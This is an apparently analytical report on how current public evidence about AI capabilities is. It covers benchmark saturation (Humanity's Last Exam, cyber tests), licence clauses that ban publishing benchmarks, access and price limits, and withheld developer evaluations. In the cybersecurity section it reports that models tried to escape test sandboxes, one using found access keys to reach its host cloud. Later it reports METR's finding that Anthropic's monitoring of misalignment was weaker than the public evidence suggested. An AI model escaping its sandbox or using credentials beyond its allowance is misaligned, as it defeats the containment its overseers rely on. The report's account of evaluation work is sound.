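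A benchmark is still informative above a score of 80%, but it becomes less precise as scores approach 100%. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the ECI formula to estimate how precisely a score on FrontierMath's hardest problems would measure a model's general ability. A score of 50% would place the model within about 0.75 ECI points, while a score of 95% would place it only within about 4, because near the top a large difference in ability produces a small difference in score. According to the post, this calculation probably overstates the noise in very high scores, which would make the 4-point figure too large.

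### From 8% to 74% on Humanity's Last Exam

By early 2025 the best models were scoring more than 90% on MMLU, a widely cited multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much harder replacement from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts from 50 countries competed for a $500,000 prize pool by contributing questions, which were meant to require graduate-level knowledge and resist a quick internet search. In the paper's original version, the organisers wrote that they had designed the test to be "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind".

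The best model in the paper scored 8%. That is too low to separate models well, so at first the exam was more useful for showing what models couldn't do. The organisers were also still correcting it. Until March 2025, Scale AI paid people to find serious errors in the questions, and the set shrank from 3,000 to 2,500.

The exam soon became more informative. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the best models gained 30 percentage points on it in one year. In Akhtar and colleagues' data, the top five models' scores spanned 11.4 points and the saturation index was only 0.22. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, a year after the preprint, and by then the 8% score was long out of date.

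In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on the exam. The model had tools, so some of the increase may be due to better elicitation. On the ECI curve, going from 8% to 74.2% in about 21 months corresponds to going from 20% to 80% in about 17 months. This is faster than the invented benchmark in the table, but slower than the pace described in the Stanford report, which remarks that tests meant to be challenging for years are saturated in months. After nearly two years, scores on the exam could still rise somewhat.

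The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Opus 5.5 on it in October 2026, the model scored 68%. The refined questions make high scores easier to trust, but scores are already near the upper end of the benchmark's useful range, so it will probably not track progress for nearly as long as the original did.

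"AI scores 8% on expert questions" was a fair summary of the paper in early 2025, but within two years the figure was too low by a factor of nine.

### Models have outgrown many hacking tests

Saturation matters more when officials use a test to judge whether a model is dangerous. In July 2026, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* described this problem in cybersecurity. Earlier benchmarks mostly consisted of isolated tasks, such as a staged hacking challenge or a search for a flaw that programmers had already fixed. The newest models were completing these too easily for the results to show what they could do against a real network.

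Armadin finds weaknesses in its clients' systems by attacking them with AI. David Slater, a co-founder, told Axios that the company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By the last quarter of 2025, Armadin considered those benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless".

This account comes from one company, Armadin, which sells the kind of testing that would replace public benchmarks. Its agents also had additional training and help from human experts, so an ordinary user with an unmodified model might not have matched their scores. But a serious attacker could put in similar effort, so the result is relevant to what skilled users can do with the models.

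Newer tests are more demanding. In June 2026 Irregular, a testing lab that works with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, released a benchmark whose tasks include running code on someone else's machine, gaining higher privileges and reaching a restricted network. The security company Wiz and the testing firm Vals AI have built similar benchmarks, and US agencies were setting up their own classified testing process. Slater wants future tests to cover longer attacks in realistic environments and to record how much effort and money the attacks take.

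Realistic tests are harder to run safely. According to Slater, models increasingly try to break out of the isolated environments where researchers test them. In one case, a model used access keys it had found to try to reach the cloud system it was running on. Testers therefore have to keep the model away from real networks while making the test environment more like one.

A full score on an old hacking test is still good evidence that a model can do the basic tasks on the test, provided it hadn't seen the answers. But the score doesn't show how much more the model can do, so a policymaker can't use it to conclude that the model is either safe to release or capable of taking down a power grid.

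### Leaks, wrong answers and obsolete tasks

A benchmark can become misleading long before its scores reach the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues found documented problems in 40 of their 60 benchmarks, including leaked questions, wrong answers and ambiguous tasks. Those 40 were also more saturated than the rest, but the problems may not be the cause. Those benchmarks were nearly two years older on average, so researchers have had longer to find faults in them.

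Leaks happen because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are freely available. A model can then answer from memory. Akhtar and colleagues cite an analysis which estimated that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. The longer a test is public, the more copies and discussions of it developers can collect, even if they try to exclude the original.

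A benchmark's faulty questions matter more as models improve, even if their number stays the same. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) cites a review that found errors in 6.49% of all MMLU questions and in 57% of the virology questions it examined. When models got 40% of MMLU right, faulty questions could account for only about a tenth of their failures, but they could account for about four-fifths of the failures of a model that scores 92%.

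If each of those errors were a wrong answer in the key, a model that knew everything would score about 93.5%. A model could score much higher only by reproducing some of the mistakes, which would suggest that it had memorised the key. Some of the errors are only unclear wording, so the true ceiling is uncertain. Small differences between models that score above 90% are therefore hard to interpret, however many questions the benchmark has.

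Some tasks also stop being relevant. San Joaquin and colleagues give the example of BIG-Bench, a large test collection that gives unscrambling letters into words the same weight as reasoning about cause and effect. They also cite "needle in a haystack" tests, where a model has to find a single fact in a long document. Many real products need a model to find several facts and reason about them together, so a perfect score on the simpler task can be accurate but a poor guide to how well the model will work in the product.

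### How a saturated score misleads

A score near the ceiling can make a model look more capable than it is. Readers may take 98% on a medical exam to mean that a model has mastered medicine, but the score covers only one set of questions, some of which the model may have seen before. In slides on their study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) describe a saturated benchmark with known faults as the worst case, because it gives people false confidence that they know what models can do.

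A high score can also hide progress. On a benchmark with the slope of ARC-AGI, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. A successor that is 10 ECI points better, which is about nine months of progress at the recent rate, should score about 89%. But if the first model is already 20 points above the benchmark's difficulty, the same improvement raises the expected score only from 98.5% to 99.8%.

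Someone who follows only that benchmark could reasonably conclude that AI has stopped improving. That mistake would be especially easy with a stagnant test, where scores level off well below 100% and seem to show a limit of the technology. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found benchmarks in older research on which progress stalled and then suddenly resumed.

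Both errors can occur on a single benchmark. In an analysis cited by Akhtar and colleagues, OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, had faulty checks that rejected working solutions. This made the models look worse than they were. OpenAI also found that scores were increasingly inflated by whether a model had seen the relevant code in training. The two errors don't necessarily cancel out, and readers can't tell from the headline score how large either one is.

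High scores aren't always a problem. If a test is valid and covers a clearly defined skill, saturation may mean that models can now do the task reliably. Whether it does depends on the quality of the questions, which a reader can't judge from the score.

### Why saturated benchmarks stay in use

San Joaquin and colleagues offer several reasons why researchers and companies keep using benchmarks that no longer distinguish between the best models. Replacing a test breaks the continuity of its leaderboard, so developers can no longer show a new model beating many older ones. It can also undermine earlier claims. A company whose model leads on a benchmark has little reason to announce that the benchmark is flawed.

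A benchmark's creators have reasons to keep it in use, since they have built software around it and their reputations may depend on it. Some benchmarks also remain in use because of their place in history. ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, is closely associated with AlexNet, the neural network whose success on it in 2012 helped start the current wave of AI.

Often nobody is responsible for retiring a benchmark. Its makers may have moved on to other work, and no regulation requires anyone to check whether it is still valid. San Joaquin and colleagues propose that government bodies could publish lists of retired benchmarks when the makers don't act. Their explanation of why old tests persist is plausible, but it comes from a review of earlier research, and they don't measure how much each reason contributes.

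An old test can still be worth running to distinguish between weaker models, such as the small ones that run on a phone. *EvalSafetyGap* suggests using saturated benchmarks as a coarse filter. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method behind the ECI, which also needs old results to compare models from different years.

But the index needs new, harder tests too. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment that puts the benchmarks on a common scale. A model that scored close to full marks on every benchmark could not be included until someone wrote harder questions.

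## Which licences and access limits decide what outsiders can measure?

Harder benchmarks keep capability estimates current only if outsiders can run them on the newest models and publish the results. Contracts, prices and release decisions can prevent both. But many contract terms apply equally to a company's old and new models, so they may reduce independent testing without shifting it towards older models. High prices, unstable preview versions and releases to selected users are more likely to push testers towards older models.

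### Bans on publishing test results

Some software contracts forbid users from publishing performance tests of the product. The database industry calls this a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In 1982 DeWitt and two colleagues published tests of several databases, in which Oracle's was very slow. *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002) gives DeWitt's account of what followed. Larry Ellison, the head of Oracle, phoned DeWitt's department chair and said, "You have to fire this guy." The university didn't, but most database companies soon added licence terms that banned publishing such tests, though IBM did not.

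A DeWitt clause in Microsoft's SQL Server licence barred customers from disclosing "the results of any benchmark test" to third parties without Microsoft's written approval (Moran, 2003, *The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause*). Customers could still run tests, but Microsoft could decide which results became public.

Databricks, a data-processing company, dropped its own DeWitt clause, a licence term restricting the publication of benchmark results, in 2021. In *Eliminating the Anti-competitive DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking*, Olsson and Xin (2021) blame these clauses for papers that hide product names behind labels such as "DBMS-X", and for comparisons that never appear. This is the most direct claim that publication bans changed what researchers published. But it comes from the company's own blog and includes no count of papers, and Databricks stood to gain from open comparisons because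 it had just set a benchmark record. If the claim is right, the bans also made old results harder to spot, since readers can't check whether an unnamed product has a newer version.

Some AI companies have similar bans. Luma AI's *Terms of Service* (2026) and Cognition AI's *Enterprise Terms of Service* (2026) use almost the same words, although Luma AI generates images and video while Cognition AI sells coding agents. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to contracts, quotes a related clause from Fireworks AI in *Acceptable Use Restrictions*. Fireworks AI runs other developers' models for its customers. The largest developers are more permissive. The table compares these terms with those of Google Cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose terms for customers on Amazon's cloud appear in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*.

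| Terms | Publishing tests | Building competing products or models |
|---|---|---|
| Luma AI, May 2026 | Users may not "publish benchmarks or performance information about the Services" | Banned, along with any use of the service to develop AI models |
| Cognition AI, January 2026 | Same words, but only for results published "publicly" | Banned without written approval |
| Fireworks AI, July 2026, as quoted by ConductAtlas | No use "for benchmarking or competitive analysis of the Service" | Banned |
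| Google Cloud, December 2025 | Allowed on conditions | Outside the benchmarking clause |
| OpenAI, May 2025 | No ban in the list of restrictions | No use of output to develop competing AI models, with some exceptions |
| Anthropic, August 2025, as reproduced by AWS | No ban in the list of restrictions | Banned without approval |

The bans in the last two columns are easy to confuse. A university that may not build a rival to Claude can still test Claude on medical cases and publish the score. A ban on competing development mainly affects rival companies and researchers who want to train a model on another model's answers. Anthropic's consumer terms contain a similar ban, as did an earlier version of xAI's *Terms of Service* for businesses.

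OpenAI writes in its *Sharing & publication policy* that "we welcome research publications related to the OpenAI API" (the interface through which other software uses a model). This matters because OpenAI made the two most-tested models in every year of Gringras and Salahshoor's audit. OpenAI's business terms don't list a publication ban for GPT-4 or GPT-5, so such a ban can't explain why researchers tested GPT-4 instead of GPT-5.

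Luma AI's ban could have more effect, because "performance information" is broad enough to cover a study of how often people mistake the company's videos for real ones. Luma AI also forbids security tests and automated access, which most benchmarks need, and can suspend an account immediately for a breach. But it reserves the right to use customers' usage data for its own benchmarking. The company has separate terms for API and enterprise customers, so the ban may not cover every researcher. Where it applies, the public has to rely more on the company's own demonstrations.

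The Fireworks AI clause may cover all benchmarking or, because it appears in a list about competition, only benchmarking that helps a competitor. ConductAtlas summarises it in the narrower sense, but a language model wrote that summary and no person read it. The clause is also unlikely to prevent much measurement of what models can do, because researchers can often run the same models elsewhere. ConductAtlas reports this type of provision on 250 of 343 platforms and labels it common, but that figure is not a count of benchmark bans, because the examples include unrelated terms such as Credit Karma's right to limit who can use its services.

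Under the December 2025 version of its terms, since replaced, Google Cloud let customers publish tests if they gave enough detail for others to repeat them. Customers also had to let Google test their public products and publish the results. Requiring that detail could improve the public record, because few papers state even the date of a test. But customers had to run the tests themselves, so a hospital could not have hired a specialist laboratory to do it. Google also required written consent for tests on behalf of other very large cloud companies, which are among the few organisations that could easily afford thorough tests.

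### The risk of losing an account

Researchers who test models for dangerous abilities can lose access even where they are free to publish their results. To find out whether a model will help with a cyberattack, they have to ask it to, which can look like misuse to the company. OpenAI forbids customers from bypassing its "safety mitigations" and can suspend those who do. Anthropic can suspend a customer if it "reasonably believes" that the customer has broken its usage rules, according to the terms that AWS reproduces.

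The rules also vary between companies. Muir, Burnat and Joinson (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. They found large differences in how strict and specific the restrictions were, and particular complications for security research, computational social science and psychology. A team that wants to run the same sensitive test on five models may therefore have to work out five sets of rules.

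In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues reported that some researchers feared suspension or legal action for testing models or releasing their findings. They propose a safe harbour, a commitment by developers not to sue or suspend people who do safety research in good faith. They argue that companies' own access programmes are not an adequate substitute, partly because a company that chooses its testers can also influence what they test.

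Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* also describes company policies on independent evaluation as "inconsistent, opaque, and burdensome", and says that researchers had to wait for unresponsive access programmes or risk their accounts. It compares company practices from the time of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, so its evidence about access is itself rather old. Joining an access programme doesn't necessarily remove the risk to a researcher's account. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program* requires safety researchers to follow the same usage policies as everyone else, and its web page has a passage for those who have received a warning or suspension.

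Researchers worried about suspension can run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on their own computers. That would skew the public evidence on dangerous abilities towards open-weight models, which are usually behind the best closed ones. This effect is plausible, but these sources document only fears and delays, without counting the studies that researchers abandoned or moved to another model. The risk of suspension is also much smaller for ordinary tests, such as exam questions, which make up a large part of the research on what AI can do.

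### Retired and changed models

When a developer retires a model, nobody outside the company can repeat a test on it unless the weights are public. For example, OpenAI has phased out the version of ChatGPT that volunteers used in the Oxford health-advice study. If another team ran the same trial with a newer model and got better results, it would be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from different volunteers or instructions. Testing the old and new models in the same trial would separate these effects.

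Retiring a model forces researchers starting new studies to use a newer one, which makes their evidence more up to date. But it also makes old results harder to correct, because critics can no longer check whether a different prompt or setting would have changed the score. A team whose model is retired halfway through a trial has to start again or publish results for a model that readers can't use.

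Silent changes are harder to deal with. OpenAI promises to notify business customers when an update "materially reduces" what its services can do, and Cognition AI promises to try to give notice of a "material degradation", but neither promise covers improvements. A company can therefore fix a weakness documented in a paper without telling the researchers, which leaves the paper out of date even though the product's name hasn't changed. Companies have good commercial reasons to announce major improvements, so the bigger risk is from small updates that affect a particular task. Some developers offer dated model versions through their APIs, which solve the problem for as long as they remain available.

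The newest models can be the least stable. Google Cloud reserved the right to change or withdraw "Preview" and "Experimental" models at any time without notice, so someone who needs six months of consistent results has good reason to choose an older, stable version. Google's publication rule strengthens that reason, because it required customers to provide everything needed to repeat a test, and a test on a preview model can't be repeated once the model is withdrawn.

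### Prices and access tiers

Price has a more direct effect, because a company's cheaper models are usually its weaker ones. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate a 10- to 100-fold difference in cost, so a benchmark that costs $50 to run on a small model would cost $500 to $5,000 on the company's leading one. Running it five times to see how much the score varies by chance would cost $2,500 to $25,000. Reasoning models also tend to write more text before they answer, which raises the cost further.

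An unfunded group can save money by testing a smaller model, but this makes AI look less capable than it is. Asking fewer questions or running the test only once also saves money, but makes the result less reliable. The group could also use a free chatbot, but the company may limit access to its best model or switch to a weaker one after a certain number of messages.

Free credits help, but they also come with delays. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program*, the company reviews applications once every three months and issues credits four to six weeks after a decision. A team that just misses a deadline could wait more than four months. At the recent rate of progress, the frontier rises by about 5 ECI points in that time, or nearly half the median gap in Gringras and Salahshoor's main analysis.

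The credits expire after a year, and OpenAI doesn't extend or renew them. If a team followed the Oxford study's schedule, its credits could expire just as reviewers asked for results from a newer model.

Nobody has measured how much of the research lag is due to price. The tier lag in Gringras and Salahshoor's audit doesn't show why researchers chose a weaker model when a better one from the same family existed. Some may have been unable to afford the better model, while others may have wanted to study the one most people use.

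### Models for selected users

Even outsiders with money can't test a model if the company won't sell them access. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the AI policy research group GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the US or not at all, as did 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. Regulation, especially data-protection law, appears to have been the main cause of 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases.

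Regional release delays probably explain very little of the lag in published research. The UK never had to wait for the model at the top of the ECI. The EU waited only once, when Anthropic released the web version of Claude 3 Opus there 71 days late. At the rate of progress before reasoning models, 71 days corresponds to about one ECI point. European researchers who used the API didn't have to wait.

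In 2026 the main limit was selective release. According to *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, no company delayed or withheld a public release in Europe in the first five months of the year. But OpenAI and Anthropic gave some models, including GPT 5.5 Cyber, GPT Rosalind and Claude Mythos, only to selected organisations. US export controls also led Anthropic to withdraw both Mythos and its widely available Fable model. Anthropic released a newer version of Fable in November.

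Limited releases create a gap that audits of published research don't measure. In Gringras and Salahshoor's audit, a paper that tested the best public model has a gap of zero, even if a few organisations were already using something much better. There would be nothing wrong with that choice of model, but a policymaker could still take the result as the limit of what AI can do. This mistake would be most serious in fields such as cybersecurity, where companies restrict models because they are so capable.

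Selected users can test these models, but the developer may restrict the purpose. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) let outside researchers try o3-mini and other models before release, but only for safety research. OpenAI could review prompts and answers, and could interrupt or cancel the service. A team that wanted to measure how well a model gave legal advice would not have qualified. The 2026 programmes may have different rules, but any programme limited to certain uses will produce more evidence about those uses than about others.

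### Open-weight models

Open-weight models avoid most of these problems. A researcher who has downloaded one can test it for years without an account and without the developer changing it. Some licences forbid particular uses, but the developer can't remove the copy. Two of the three models in the Oxford study, Llama 3 and Command R+, have public weights, so another team could still repeat the experiment with those two.

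Open-weight models have the disadvantage of trailing the best closed ones. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that in December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A test of the best open-weight model therefore understates current hacking ability more than it does general ability.

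A three-month lag, about 3.5 ECI points at the recent rate of progress, is still short compared with the lag in most research. The typical paper in Gringras and Salahshoor's audit was nearly 15 points behind on the day it appeared. A team that tested the best open-weight model and published a preprint within a few weeks would be far more up to date than the typical paper. Results are old mostly because researchers use *old* open-weight models. These are convenient because researchers already have them installed and can compare new results with earlier ones.

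The best open-weight models are often too large for an ordinary computer, so a small group has to rent expensive hardware, pay a hosting company such as Fireworks AI and accept its terms, or use a smaller version. A paper on "open models" may therefore describe a model much weaker than the best one anyone could download.

### Licences on data

Licences affect the reuse of both tests and their results. Copyright generally doesn't protect individual facts, so anyone can repeat that a model scored 8% on an exam. Licence terms matter more when someone wants to copy a whole dataset, combine it with other data or publish an updated version.

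Epoch AI releases its data on AI models under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt the data if they give credit. The US Department of Labor uses the same licence for O*NET, a database of the tasks people do in different occupations. Economists combine such task lists with judgements about what AI can do to create exposure measures, which score how far an occupation's tasks overlap with AI's abilities. O*NET's licence lets them publish the results freely, but a measure based on judgements about GPT-4 still estimates exposure to GPT-4, even if the task list is new.

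Providers of paid indices usually let subscribers use the data internally but limit what they can republish. A government analyst might see a current figure in a paid index but cite an older, free one because other people can check it. However, the ECI is both free and current, so anyone can get a recent general estimate without paying. Paid data is more likely to matter for specialised questions, such as how employers in a particular industry use AI.

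The owner of a private test set keeps the questions secret so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from running the test on new models. If the owner loses interest or funding, no new results appear. Anyone can run a public test on the latest model, though the score may be less reliable if the questions have leaked into the model's training data.

Licences can also make it harder to study how old the evidence is. They are part of the reason Gringras and Salahshoor could check so few full texts. This documented effect is on the audit of the research, not on which models the researchers had tested.

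### Do the terms matter if nobody enforces them?

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) doubt that many AI companies' terms of use would hold up in court. They argue that copyright probably doesn't protect a model's weights or output, so it is unclear what the company is licensing. A company could sue for breach of contract instead, but federal copyright law may override a contract that tries to recreate the control copyright would give. Laws against hacking and breaking digital locks offer little help either. Henderson and Lemley found that some developers had suspended accounts, but none had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms.

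Henderson and Lemley focus on terms against competition and misuse, so their argument against enforcement applies to publication bans only by extension. It suggests that a researcher who published a forbidden benchmark would be unlikely to end up in court. But a company can close an account without going to court, and losing access partway through can end a study. They also say that restrictive terms "chill good faith research", and give this as one reason courts should not enforce them.

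*The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) cites earlier research which found that terms can keep deterring people even after the law has made them void. Newman and Sawicki's own study of the terms of 86 AI tools covers copyright, disputes and companies' power to change the contract, but not benchmark bans. They found that the overwhelming majority of the terms allow the company to make changes at any time. A team therefore can't be sure that it will still have permission to publish when its study is finished.

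However, a clause can't deter people who don't know about it. Newman and Sawicki cite a study in which only 0.2% of internet users clicked through to the terms. Any deterrent effect is therefore probably strongest at universities, hospitals and testing companies whose lawyers read contracts. These organisations are also best able to run a large, careful study, so even a rarely noticed ban could prevent some valuable work.

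Databricks' change of policy offers a way to test whether publication bans suppress results. If they do, independent benchmarks that name Databricks should have become more common after 2021, compared with benchmarks of rivals that kept their bans. Olsson and Xin announced the change, so they couldn't report its effects. Researchers could make the same comparison between AI products with and without a ban. Existing studies of AI contracts examine the terms, not what researchers did or didn't publish, so they can't show how many results are missing.

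## Why does newer evidence held by developers and governments go unused?

Developers test their models before release, so their measurements are newer than any in journals. They publish some of these, but analysts often discount them because the company reporting the score also sells the model. Developers and governments keep other results secret. Readers can check or adjust a published score, but they can only infer secret results from whatever information becomes public.

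### What developers choose to publish

Developers usually announce a new model with a blog post full of benchmark scores, and many also publish a system card, a longer report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. These scores are the most current public evidence because they describe a model on the day it comes out, but the company decides which ones to include.

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% were each highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared for only one model. The most popular, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in slightly under half of the announcements, and the tenth most popular appeared in about a quarter.

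An analyst comparing two companies' newest models may find few tests that both companies report. The analyst could use an older, widely used benchmark, but both models may score too close to the maximum for it to separate them.

Companies also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench was designed to measure coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers also helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores, including ten from OpenAI.

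Criticism of a benchmark doesn't seem to deter developers. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with peer-reviewed research. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the exam came after FutureHouse's report.

None of the 231 benchmarks tests for bias or safety problems. Companies usually put such results in system cards, which Baack and colleagues left out, so this finding is about what companies advertise, not what they test. The study also can't show how much developers hide, because a company that ran 40 benchmarks and announced its best 15 would look the same as one that ran only 15.

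### Are the published scores accurate?

A company can choose which scores to publish and still report each one correctly. Epoch AI checked this by running GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, on one leading model from each of eight developers.

| Model | Score reported by developer (%) | Epoch AI's own result (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
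| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 (outside tester) | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. However, the test for each model would miss any exaggeration smaller than about four to six points. On average, the seven scores that developers reported themselves are 1.1 points too high, with a margin of error of about 2 points, so the true average exaggeration is unlikely to be much more than 3 points.

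An error of that size is small compared with the effect of using an old model. For a model that scores 85%, a 3-percentage-point exaggeration would equal about 1 ECI point on a steep benchmark like ARC-AGI, or about 3 on a gradual one like WeirdML. The model in a typical paper is nearly 15 ECI points behind when the paper is published.

The check covers only one benchmark, and outsiders can run it, so developers have a good reason to report their scores accurately. They have less reason to be careful with their own private tests. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos model, uses the company's own index scores but sensibly warns that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the scores relative to Epoch AI's.

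### Should analysts trust interested sources?

Readers have good reason to be wary of a company's account of its own product. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers use narrow tests to support sweeping conclusions, with GPQA as the main example. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is weaker evidence about other sciences or open-ended questions. It does little to establish that the model has graduate-level reasoning in general, because the test covers only those three subjects.

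Salaudeen and colleagues suggest that policymakers ask what a company is claiming, what it tested and whether the two match. An analyst who does this can accept a score and still reject the company's interpretation of it.

Relying only on peer-reviewed work means using older evidence. According to Baack and colleagues, leading AI conferences take five to six months to publish a paper after the submission deadline. The frontier rises by about 6 or 7 ECI points in that time. Peer review doesn't reliably prevent sweeping conclusions either, since about half of the abstracts in Gringras and Salahshoor's audit were about AI in general.

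A company has a commercial reason to overstate how useful its model is, but it has a reason to understate the model's dangerous abilities if a high score could delay the release. A reassuring safety score from a developer therefore deserves more suspicion than an alarming one.

Some figures are hard to use even for readers who trust the company. Anthropic appeared to claim that Mythos had made its employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that almost nothing was public about the survey behind this claim or what the company meant by it. Yet the figure was almost the only direct public evidence of how much AI was speeding up work at AI companies. As Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, public benchmarks can't measure this effect, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

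### Models that companies keep to themselves

Companies also have models that the public can't use. In November 2026, the Axios article *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates spoke to Axios and said the models were unreleased because of safety concerns. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

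Internal models are inevitably somewhat ahead of public ones, because companies test models before releasing them. At the recent rate of progress, three months of testing would put an internal model about 3.5 ECI points ahead. The people Axios spoke to described a larger lead ("far more powerful"), but the article gives no scores.

Analysts can still learn from what the models produce. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Other mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model, so the source's stake in the result doesn't matter. The proof sets a minimum for what an expert working with that model could do by that date.

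The proof is strong evidence that internal models can do some extraordinary mathematics, but weak evidence of how reliably they do it, and even weaker evidence of how well they perform in law or medicine. It doesn't show how many other problems the model failed to solve, how much the mathematician contributed or what the attempt cost, and companies choose which successes to announce.

### What METR saw and the public didn't

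METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has seen some of the evidence that Anthropic withholds. In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026). Some of its section headings refer to one of the models only as "Model 2". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

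The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples Anthropic had not made public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have been too reassured. Outsiders can't examine the examples, but they can lower their own confidence because METR lowered its.

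Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review but did neither. It did redact METR's next publication, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR writes that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. The company said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on them.

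The main conclusions did reach the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included, which may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Public analysts can use these figures, but they can't judge whether the redacted evidence supports METR's interpretation.

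*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it added that the factor might plausibly have passed that level. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

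The public report's wording was defensible, but it made models that were close to a threshold sound comfortably below it. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Policymakers did not learn this until November, about three months after the public report.

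### The restricted cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They don't state a reason for the secrecy, but they write that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Publishing the details would give attackers the same information.

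The statement gives only one of the five parts of a capability estimate, the task, and describes it in general terms. It doesn't make clear how much of the work the models did themselves, so an analyst can't use the findings to determine how good a particular model is at cryptography or how quickly that ability developed.

The statement is still informative. Two companies made such discoveries independently, which makes a fluke or an exaggeration by one of them less likely. Both say that the post-quantum standards, newer encryption methods that can also resist quantum computers, are unaffected because they use different mathematics, so the flaws are probably in the older methods those standards are meant to replace. Anthropic and OpenAI also moved up their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. Such a switch is expensive, so it is better evidence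 than the statement alone that they take the problem seriously.

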